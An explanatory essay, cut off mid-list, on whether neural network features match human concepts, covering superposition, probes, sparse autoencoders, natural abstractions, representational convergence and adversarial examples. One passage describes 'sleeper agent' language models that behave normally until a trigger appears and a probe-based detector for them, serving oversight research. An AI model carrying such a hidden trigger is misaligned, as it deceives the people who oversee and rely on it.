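# Do the features learned by neural networks match human concepts?

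## What a learned feature is and how researchers look for one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the layout and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody specifies which properties of an input the network should detect. A network that sorts photographs of animals may still develop an internal quantity that rises whenever a photograph contains a snout. Researchers then say the network has learned a feature.

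Many researchers expect learned features to be the concepts people already use. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning: people rely on concepts when they classify images or write text, networks now do the same tasks, so networks must have developed the same concepts. But a task rarely has only one solution. A network can learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the wolf photos, and then mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Freiesleben thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal calculations of trained networks, tries to find out which are which.

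### From an input to a direction

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer consists of many neurons in parallel, so one input produces a list of activations, called the activation vector h. For a layer of two neurons, h is a point on a sheet of paper, and for a layer of four thousand, it is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but lengths and angles work there as they do on paper.

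Language models add one complication. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token a starting vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result. In the notation of a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector after layer ℓ is

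h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector once the attention step has made its addition. The running total goes by the name of residual stream.

A direction in activation space is an arrow of length one. If a network represents "this text is in Korean" as a direction d, more evidence of Korean moves the activation vector h further along d. The dot product d·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries, then roughly measures how strongly the property is present. In the best-known example, from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if the same step changed gender for many words.

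Image networks show a similar pattern. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activation vectors for the two separate pictures added up to approximately the vector for the combined picture. This also held for ten further examples, but not for the raw pixels, so the additivity comes from the network. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if objects corresponded to directions.

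A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis of the space. Those axes matter inside an MLP block because ReLU acts on each number separately. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the axes, so a feature there can point in any direction.

### Three definitions of a feature

Most discussions of features start from properties that people can name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah gives the curve detectors and car detectors of an image network as easy cases, but objects that a definition based on them is human-centric. Such a definition excludes any feature people do not understand. It also makes it trivial to ask whether features match human concepts, because if a feature must be nameable to count, every feature matches one by definition.

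In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) prefer to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By this definition, a feature could be a chemical structure that chemists have not yet named but that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use. They concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can train the hypothetical larger network to check.

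In the broadest definition, a feature is any variable the network uses in its computation. Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program whose variable names have been lost. The weights are the instructions, the activations are the memory, and the analyst has to work out which parts of memory form a single variable and what each variable holds. Such a variable need not describe the input. For example, a network might keep a count of how often a step has run, as programs do.

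A snout detector is a feature under all of these definitions. The unnamed protein structure is not a feature if features must be nameable, and the counter probably qualifies only as a variable. Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues accept that every function of the input is a feature, because "cat or car" would then be as much a feature as "cat".

Researchers switch between these senses. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and say it need not have a natural human description. But shortly afterwards they describe a feature as a representation of a human-interpretable concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things called features. According to the paper, all they have in common is that each is an internal unit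 on which a researcher can intervene.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, which is the neuron or direction inside the network, and its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. Only the content can match a human concept. The useful sense of "feature" is therefore a property of the input, or of the calculation, that a network represents internally, usually through a neuron or a direction.

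Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Having a concept includes being able to judge fairly competently whether it applies to a given thing. A human concept is therefore a category or quantity that people already recognise and can apply reliably to new cases. The set of human concepts changes over time; "smartphone", for example, was not one a hundred years ago.

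### Linear form and intelligibility are separate claims

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store features as directions. Whether people can understand what a direction stands for is a separate question, but researchers often conflate the two. In the strong version of the hypothesis, directions are the best description of every concept in the network, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of them. In the weak version, directions are the best description of some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one.

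A feature can be easy to understand without being a single direction, as the days of the week show. A straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although Monday follows Sunday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. A circle takes two dimensions, and no rotation of the axes splits it into two independent one-dimensional features. When the researchers altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the effects indicated that these models use them for arithmetic with weekdays and months.

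Later work suggests that the weekday circle is not continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence rotated the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle, so a smooth curve drawn through them may include points that represent nothing.

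Conversely, a network could keep its counter along a straight direction, and someone reading only its inputs and outputs might never find a word for it. Failed searches are therefore hard to interpret. If nobody can find a nameable direction for some ability, the network may be using features that people lack, or familiar ones in a form that a search for directions misses.

### Three properties in two dimensions

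Networks seem to have a reason for not giving each feature its own neuron, and a small example with numbers shows it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three properties to represent: the text is in Korean, it contains an academic citation, it contains a web request (the message a browser sends to fetch a page). Three arrows cannot all stand at right angles on a flat sheet. They can stand 120 degrees apart:

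- Korean: (1, 0)
- citation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- web request: (−0.5, −0.87)

Elhage and colleagues studied small networks of this kind. The vector x lists the strengths of the three properties, and the columns of the matrix W are the three arrows. The network compresses x into h = Wx and then computes an estimate of x, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When the bias b is zero, the results are as follows.

| What the text contains | Activation vector h | Recovered strengths (Korean, citation, web request) |
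|---|---|---|
| Korean only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| a citation only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| a web request only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Korean and a citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A property that appears alone is recovered perfectly. For example, the Korean vector gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two arrows, but ReLU turns those readings into zero. Two properties at once are each recovered at half strength, and three at once cancel out and look exactly like a blank page. Elhage and colleagues call this cross-talk "interference."

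Whether the arrangement is useful depends on how often the properties occur together. If each appears independently in one text in twenty, about 5 per cent of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, the figure is 57 per cent. The results from the trained toy networks fit this pattern. Given two dimensions and five properties of unequal importance, the networks stored only the two most important properties when the properties were common. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, arranged in opposed pairs. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

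Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store many more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

In the example, neither neuron corresponds to a single property. The second, for instance, has a value of 0.87 for a citation and −0.87 for a web request. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several inputs that look unrelated to people. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

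Superposition would explain such neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the network predicts that property's word with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the four, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore predicts better when the neuron responds to two properties, which counts against the idea that a large enough network would give every feature its own neuron.

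### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a concept that a person has chosen. The researcher collects texts, labels each one (Korean or not), records the activation vectors, and trains a small classifier on them:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p agrees with the labels. In the two-neuron example, w = (10, 0) and b = −5 work. A text with only Korean gets p = 0.993, a text with only a citation gets practically zero, and a text with both gets exactly 0.5 because the two features interfere.

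An accurate probe shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed on patterns it creates itself, so careful studies add controls. Probes can only find concepts that somebody thought to label, so even a thousand successful probes would not show how much else the network represents.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned dictionary:

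f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The first line computes how active each dictionary entry is. The second multiplies each entry's direction, a column of W_d, by its activity and adds the results to produce a reconstruction ĥ. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity, weighted by λ. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Designers also usually fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

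If the dictionary contains an arrow pointing straight at the citation vector (−0.5, 0.87), the penalty for rebuilding that vector is 1 × λ. A dictionary of arrows along the two axes can rebuild it just as exactly, from 0.5 of one arrow and 0.87 of another, but the penalty is 1.37 × λ. Training therefore tends towards the three slanted arrows, even though the SAE is given no definition of a citation.

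Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The resulting dictionary entries are unlabeled directions. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which an entry is most active and proposes a label. A probe starts from human concepts, whereas this method brings them in only at the end, and a plausible label can make an entry seem more coherent than it is. Researchers disagree about how much networks need this unpacking. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of an SAE.

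### Intervention

Both tools find correlations, and an intervention tests whether the network uses what they found. The researcher changes an activation while the network is running and watches the output. To remove a feature with direction w (of length one), the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·w)w, which has no component along w. To strengthen the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of w. In patching, the researcher copies part of the activation from one input into the run on another. Freiesleben's test for representation requires both correlation and intervention. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's effect on the prediction.

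Interventions have side effects when directions overlap. Removing the Korean direction from the vector for a text that contains only a citation changes the vector from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87). The recovered strength of "citation" drops from 1 to 0.75, even though the text contains no Korean. A null result is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### What a feature may turn out to be

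Some features are human concepts. A child who has learned "dog" can recognize a breed she has never seen, and a network's dog feature would have to be about as reliable on new photographs to count as the same concept.

A non-human feature tracks a real regularity that people neither perceive nor have a concept of, much as a dog follows a real scent trail that its owner doesn't notice. Freiesleben cites evidence that image networks rely on textures of this sort, which help predict the right label but which people do not use.

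Other features, called computational features, describe the network's calculation. When someone adds up a shopping bill on paper, the 1 they carry to the tens column records the state of the sum and doesn't correspond to any item on the bill. Computational features similarly record an intermediate result or mark a position in a text.

The last possibility is a method artefact, an apparent feature that the interpretability method has produced. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with a spare dictionary entry can point that entry at (0.5, 0.87), the vector for Korean text with a citation. This lowers the loss because the SAE can represent such text with one active entry instead of two. The dictionary then lists "Korean citation" as a feature, although it is not one of the network's three features.

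These categories overlap in some cases. The 1 carried when adding numbers is a computational feature, but it is also a concept children learn at school. A non-human feature becomes a human concept once people learn to recognise it.

Whether features have names matters a lot to people who oversee AI systems. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one, as Barez and colleagues point out. Examining the model's internals might help if the overseer knows what to look for. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a detector for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous and took the difference between its average activations after a "yes" and after a "no". This difference, used as a direction, separated triggered from ordinary inputs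 almost perfectly, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50. The researchers started from a question in plain English, but nobody can write such a question for a feature without a name. The survey describes the study of unnamed features as underexplored.

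## The view that networks converge on human concepts

If capable networks learned the concepts people already have, an overseer would know what to look for inside them. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has made the most ambitious case that they will. Starting from physics, he argues that the world has a limited number of good summaries, that people have found many of them, and that other capable learners should find the same ones.

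### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear is a vast number of atoms rattling around. An engineer who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox can ignore the atoms and keep one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that most physical systems allow such a summary. The hypothesis has three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
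- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

The case for abstractability is that information about the details of a physical system is lost over time. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about where one ball starts grows with every collision, and an observer soon can't tell where any of the balls are. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box never change, so these facts are still useful later and further away. They are also the quantities behind the ideal gas law. Facts that are useful in many places are also likely to be useful for a particular learner's goals, so learners with quite different goals should end up tracking them.

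As evidence for human-compatibility, Wentworth points out that a child can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one category among all the possible ways of grouping atoms, so the child must already have a short list of candidates. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth explains the short list by suggesting that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuum of almost-tree concepts it could learn instead. However, children share a brain design as well as a world, so the short list could come from the brain.

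Direct tests have made little progress. In a follow-up, Wentworth built an artificial world of randomly linked variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The regions shared information along only about 3 to 10 dimensions, which supports abstractability. The result can't support human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network. To test human-compatibility, Wentworth suggested simulating ordinary objects as many small pieces, computing how each piece's final position depends on every piece's starting position, and checking whether the strongest patterns correspond to whole objects. A reader tried this with a simple particle simulation, but the computed values grew extremely large even for an arrangement that looked stable.

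### Natural latents, worked through for a coin

In 2021 Wentworth was not sure what a theorem about convergence should look like. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives one. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. The theorem concerns latents that meet two conditions, which a coin of unknown bias illustrates.

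Suppose a box holds eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Someone draws one coin, flips it 1,000 times and records the results as X₁, then flips it 1,000 more times and records those results as X₂. Let Λ be the identity of the drawn coin.

The first condition, mediation, is that the parts are independent of each other given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

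Someone who doesn't know which coin it is can take the 702 heads in the first batch as strong evidence that the second will have about 700, but the first batch adds nothing for someone who already knows it is the 70 per cent coin.

The other condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits (a fair flip has one bit of uncertainty), and ε is a small number. A batch with 702 heads almost rules out the 60 and 80 per cent coins. A single batch identifies the right coin more than 99.8 per cent of the time, even in the hardest case, the fair coin.

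A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. It must contain enough information to mediate between the batches, but only information that can be read from either one. "Heads came up more often" is easy to read from either batch unless the coin is fair, but it contains too little to mediate. Someone who knew only that would still learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 702 heads in the first. "The coin's identity plus the result of flip 17" mediates, but it contains too much, because the result of flip 17 can't be read from the second batch. The coin's identity alone satisfies both conditions, provided there are enough flips. With one flip per batch, neither batch would reveal the coin, and no useful natural latent would exist.

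The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ mediates with error ε_med, and Λ′ is redundant with error ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Anything the two batches have in common must pass through the mediator. A redundant variable is present in both batches, so the mediator must contain it.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates exactly. For Λ′ they take the median of a batch, which for coin flips is whichever side came up more often. The two batches are likely to disagree about the median only if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is uncertain for about 6 per cent of coins, by roughly one bit each. That suggests an error of 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem,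 someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most about 0.12 bits.

Two minds, Alice and Bob, can explain the same flips with different latents. Alice uses the identity of the coin, and Bob can use any latent that mediates. He might even memorise the entire first batch, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows the whole batch learns nothing more by looking at it. Alice's latent is still a function of Bob's, since the coin can be worked out from the flips he memorised. Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could choose if and only if it is natural. The "only if" holds because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must be readable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

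With a person in Alice's place and a neural network in Bob's, this is a guarantee that the network's latents contain the person's concept. It rests on four assumptions:

- Both make the same predictions about the two parts of the world.
- Both divide that piece of the world into the same parts.
- The latents of each account for all the dependence between the parts.
- A natural latent exists, at least approximately, which is not true of every system.

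The theorem also applies when its conditions are only approximately met. But it doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob will learn a shared feature. If Bob memorises the flips, nothing in his head represents the coin. Alice's concept can be computed from what he stores, but he may never compute it, and computing a complicated concept could be as hard as solving the original problem.

Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument to fill this gap. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel will often store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs will often track it. Both points seem plausible for neural networks, but neither is part of the proof. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary words refer to natural latents. Temperature is a good candidate, because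 distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium share a temperature and are otherwise almost independent. "Justice" is a worse one because, as a commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post objected, it probably depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history.

### Universality in image networks

People who examine real networks have reached a similar view by observation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims. One is universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. The best examples in the paper come from the early layers of image networks. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks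 the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Both appeared in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.

Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Correlated neurons in two networks could still detect different things; for example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would usually fire on the same photographs. A proper demonstration would identify several features in detail, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time. Olah and colleagues also say that if researchers found a feature in artificial networks first, and neuroscientists then discovered it in animals, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. High-low frequency detectors might provide this evidence, but curve detectors can't, because neuroscientists already believed that brains have them.

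### Three arguments for a shared model of reality

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, and even on images rather than text are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On their view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure behind them.

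One argument for convergence is that fewer representations work well enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. A network that only has to distinguish huskies from wolves can rely on snow in the picture, but one that must also identify the season and the breed has to represent the snow and the animal separately. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves a huge number of tasks, so few representations should work for all of them.

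Another argument is that if there is a best representation, two large networks both have the capacity to express it, while two small ones may not and may learn different approximations. Capacity alone would not make networks converge, because a network with a billion weights could also fit its data in some convoluted way of its own. The remaining argument is therefore that deep networks tend towards simple fits, a tendency Huh and colleagues expect to grow with size.

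They also work out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. A representation f gives every observation a vector, and the dot product f(a)·f(b) measures how similar the network takes a and b to be. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution is

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c,

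where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. Two things that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of log 4, about 1.39, plus c. Now let every event in the world produce exactly one image and one sentence, with no two events sharing either. The images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same table of similarities without sharing any data.

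Real images and sentences don't match up one to one. No sentence captures everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails in such cases, and suggest that two models can then agree only on the information their inputs share. They also limit the argument to systems that perform many tasks well. A network that only predicts protein structures may do better with shortcuts that no other system would use.

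### Human concepts in the training data

Language models have a much more direct route to human concepts. People wrote their training text and chose words that mark the distinctions they care about. A model predicts the caption under a photograph better if it represents the photograph in the terms that caption writers use. This applies even to concepts with no special basis in physics. Legislators and judges decide what counts as trespass in law, for example, and tracking that concept helps a model predict court rulings. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued more generally that an unnatural concept becomes natural once enough influential people use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere.

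Training on human text is probably the safest argument that language models have human concepts, but it also makes those models weaker evidence for Wentworth's view that networks converge on them. A language model could have a feature for trees because the concept is a natural way to divide up the world, or because English has a word for it. Systems that learn without human examples provide better evidence. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found a broad range of human chess concepts by probing AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games, though probing alone can't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts.

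### From agreement among models to agreement with people

Much of the evidence for this view shows that networks resemble one another, which doesn't establish that they resemble people. Two networks may have similar representations because both capture the world's natural categories, or because both were trained on photographs from the internet, with similar architectures and the same training algorithm. Huh and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems could converge on human-like representations because researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

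An example from Olah and colleagues shows that different networks can learn the same feature even when it doesn't match a concept people already have. High-low frequency detectors recur across networks, but the researchers had not expected them and at first found them confusing. People understood the feature quickly once they had studied it, but they had to learn it from the networks.

Some of Huh and colleagues' arguments also apply to people better than others. The argument from many tasks applies best, because a person uses one brain for everything, and Huh and colleagues point out that evolution shaped human vision for jobs that engineers also give to networks, such as separating an object from its background. The argument from capacity applies less well, because if only very large networks can reach the best representation, the brain may not have reached it. A solution that is simple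 for a network also need not be simple for a brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that larger and more competent models should match brain activity better, and it makes explicit that this prediction depends on the extra premise that brains share the ideal representation.

Colour allows a direct comparison with people. Huh and colleagues derived distances between colours from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models trained on text. Both sets of distances roughly matched how people perceive colours. This is good evidence that quite different data can lead to a human-like result. But people with colour vision wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so neither source is independent of human perception.

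Even the agreement between models is in dispute. Huh and colleagues' vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a weaker trend under stricter measures. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent match may be spurious correlation.

People don't all share one set of concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island, besides the two they are sailing between, and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency port, though the island is sometimes entirely imaginary. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited this as evidence that concepts depend on jobs and tools. Another commenter distinguished two hypotheses. Under the "unique abstraction hypothesis", every capable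 mind ends up with the same concepts. Under the "useful" one, there are many good concepts, but few enough that a capable AI's concepts will probably include ours. Wentworth's answer, which is close to the second hypothesis, is that goals and surroundings influence which abstractions a mind picks but not the set it picks from.

### Human-like near human ability, alien beyond it

Some people who expect convergence doubt that it will last. Olah has conjectured that intelligibility rises and falls as models grow stronger. He suggests that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Models near human ability have clear, familiar concepts, but the concepts of still stronger models become increasingly alien. The argument from capacity gives some support to this last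 step. If large networks keep approaching an optimum that the brain never reached, their concepts could become more alike while becoming less like human ones.

Wentworth expects that people will be able to use most unfamiliar concepts, at least until machines have so much computing power that some of their concepts no longer fit in a human brain. For example, people who have never seen snow would quickly recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere cold. A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, similarly argues that humans can't see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Wentworth adds that people can refer to a summary too large to hold in mind. For example, biologists can name the DNA sequence shared by trees of one species, study it and ask what it predicts, even though nobody can recite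 it.

I find the reply reasonable, but it changes the claim.

The hypothesis was originally about the concepts people use in everyday thought, while the reply is about concepts they could acquire, as people have acquired the concept of radio waves since 1700. Under this broader version, Wentworth could be right even if a network were full of features that nobody can name today, but an overseer would still have to learn those features one by one.

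### What would count against the view

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Two systems play a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels, with the same view of the grid and the same limit on the length of their programs. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, so it would develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for a white rim and a black 4 by 4 centre, so it would develop "rim" and "centre". The essay concludes that shared concepts come from shared senses, limits and goals, and hardly at all from the world.

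However, the game is an odd test because each round starts from a random arrangement. If the pixels are independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other, so there is no interesting natural latent to find and only the goals can shape the concepts. A fairer test would use a world with its own structure, such as one containing gases, gears or animals.

The defender who replied to the essay accepts that different goals should not matter much in such a world, and says that a standard way to falsify the hypothesis is to show that systems with different goals and constraints fail to converge. The defender adds that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and the systems must actually acquire them, because weaker or narrower systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. This condition is sensible, but it lets anyone blame a failed test on a system that was not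 capable enough. Researchers therefore need to fix a measure of general ability before they look at the concepts.

The view predicts that capable networks with different designs and training objectives should share features, and should share more of them as they improve. The shared features should be ones that people have or can learn from a few examples, even when the networks' training data contain no captions, text or other human labels. Because natural abstractions are supposed to be discrete, a network's category should either match the human one or differ from it plainly, as "oak" differs from "tree". If a network's "tree" feature stayed slightly but consistently different from the human concept, however much the network learned about trees, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. A feature that many capable networks share and rely on, but that people cannot learn even after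 long practice, would also be evidence against it.

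## The view that networks use real patterns people do not perceive

Image classifiers seem to share features that people cannot see. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known case, researchers took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled a panda and added what looks like faint static. People can't tell the two pictures apart, but the network labelled the new one a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

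The static is calculated, not random. A network's output depends smoothly on the pixels, so the calculus used to adjust the weights during training can also give the effect of each pixel on the output. An attacker repeatedly calculates these effects and nudges every pixel in the direction that makes "gibbon" more likely, keeping the total change below a small limit.

A picture built to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and they often give it the same wrong label. Perhaps the networks have all learned the same real patterns, and attackers are tampering with those. Most researchers blamed overfitting, as Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), meaning that the networks had memorised accidental quirks of their training photographs. But quirks memorised by one network should not affect another.

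### How a pattern can be reliable and invisible

A made-up example shows that a network could use a real pattern that people cannot see. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that in photographs of cats each number is shifted from its average by 0.002, up or down in a fixed pattern, and that in photographs of dogs each is shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. Everything else in the picture makes each number vary by about 0.05, 25 times as much, so nobody could see the pattern.

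A network can still detect the pattern by taking the difference between each of the 3,072 numbers and its average, then adding the differences where the cat pattern goes up and subtracting them where it goes down. The random variations mostly cancel out. The total averages 6.1 for cats and −6.1 for dogs, with a spread of 2.8, so its sign correctly identifies the animal in almost 99 per cent of photographs.

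An attacker can make the network fail by changing each number by one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness steps. Together these changes move the total by 3,072/255, or about 12. The average total for cats drops from 6.1 to −5.9, and the network is right less than 2 per cent of the time. A pointed ear is much harder to attack. If the ear changes 100 of the numbers by 0.15 each, it contributes 15 to a separate total for those numbers, and the attacker's one-step changes can move that total by only 0.4.

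Real pixels are correlated, so real patterns won't be this simple. But the example shows why a pattern made up of a very large number of very small contributions can be predictive, invisible and fragile at once.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into definitions and tested it. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled so that over all images its average is zero and its variance is one. A feature is ρ-useful if

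E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0,

where δ is any change the attacker may make. This is the same average, but after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature clearly passes the first test, but the attacker can destroy or reverse its connection with the label.

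In the example, the faint pattern has an average of 0.91 before the attack and −0.88 after it. If the ear has the right shape in 90 per cent of photographs, its average is 0.80 before the attack and 0.77 after it. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness, so it does not favour the ear. In adversarial training, engineers attack the network during training and train it on the altered images. This method depends on the average after the attack, so it pushes the network towards the ear.

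These definitions don't mention people. Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but non-robustness is only a rough guide to which features people lack. A broad pattern of light across a whole picture could remain after every small change and still match no human concept, and a person might barely make out a faint pencil line that a small change would erase.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

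To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were almost the only useful ones:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph x, choose a target class t.
3. Search for an altered photograph x′, within a small distance ε of x, that minimises L(x′, t), the classifier's error if the correct label were t.
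4. Store x′ with the label t and throw away the original label.
5. Train a new classifier on the stored pairs, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

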